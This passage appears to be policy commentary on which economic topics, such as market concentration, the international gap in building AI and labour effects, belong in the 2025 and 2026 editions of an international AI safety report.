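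A safety assessment should divide the gap between countries into separate questions, because some are closer to safety experts' work than others. The World Bank and other development organisations already know the barriers to using AI well. Safety experts' usual work is much closer to the question of whether a government can inspect and test a foreign model before the country's hospitals rely on it. The 2025 edition concentrated on who builds AI, a question that falls somewhere between these two.

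Market concentration also combines economic and safety problems. Competition authorities are the right bodies to study chip prices and profit margins. They are less likely to know whether two models share a hidden flaw, or whether a developer cut its safety testing short to release a model before a rival. Bengio and colleagues still discuss both safety problems in the 2026 edition, so they removed mostly the economics. On these tests the cut was reasonable, although they should have told readers about it.

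Which economic effects belong in the assessment depends on how strictly one reads the question about frontier capability. Concentration and the gap in building AI come from the cost of reaching the frontier, not from what the models do. If only the models' abilities count, both topics drop out, which would match the 2026 edition. But the same reading would remove much of the labour section, including the loss of freelance writing jobs to the first version of ChatGPT, and leave mainly the scenarios in which AI can do almost any job.
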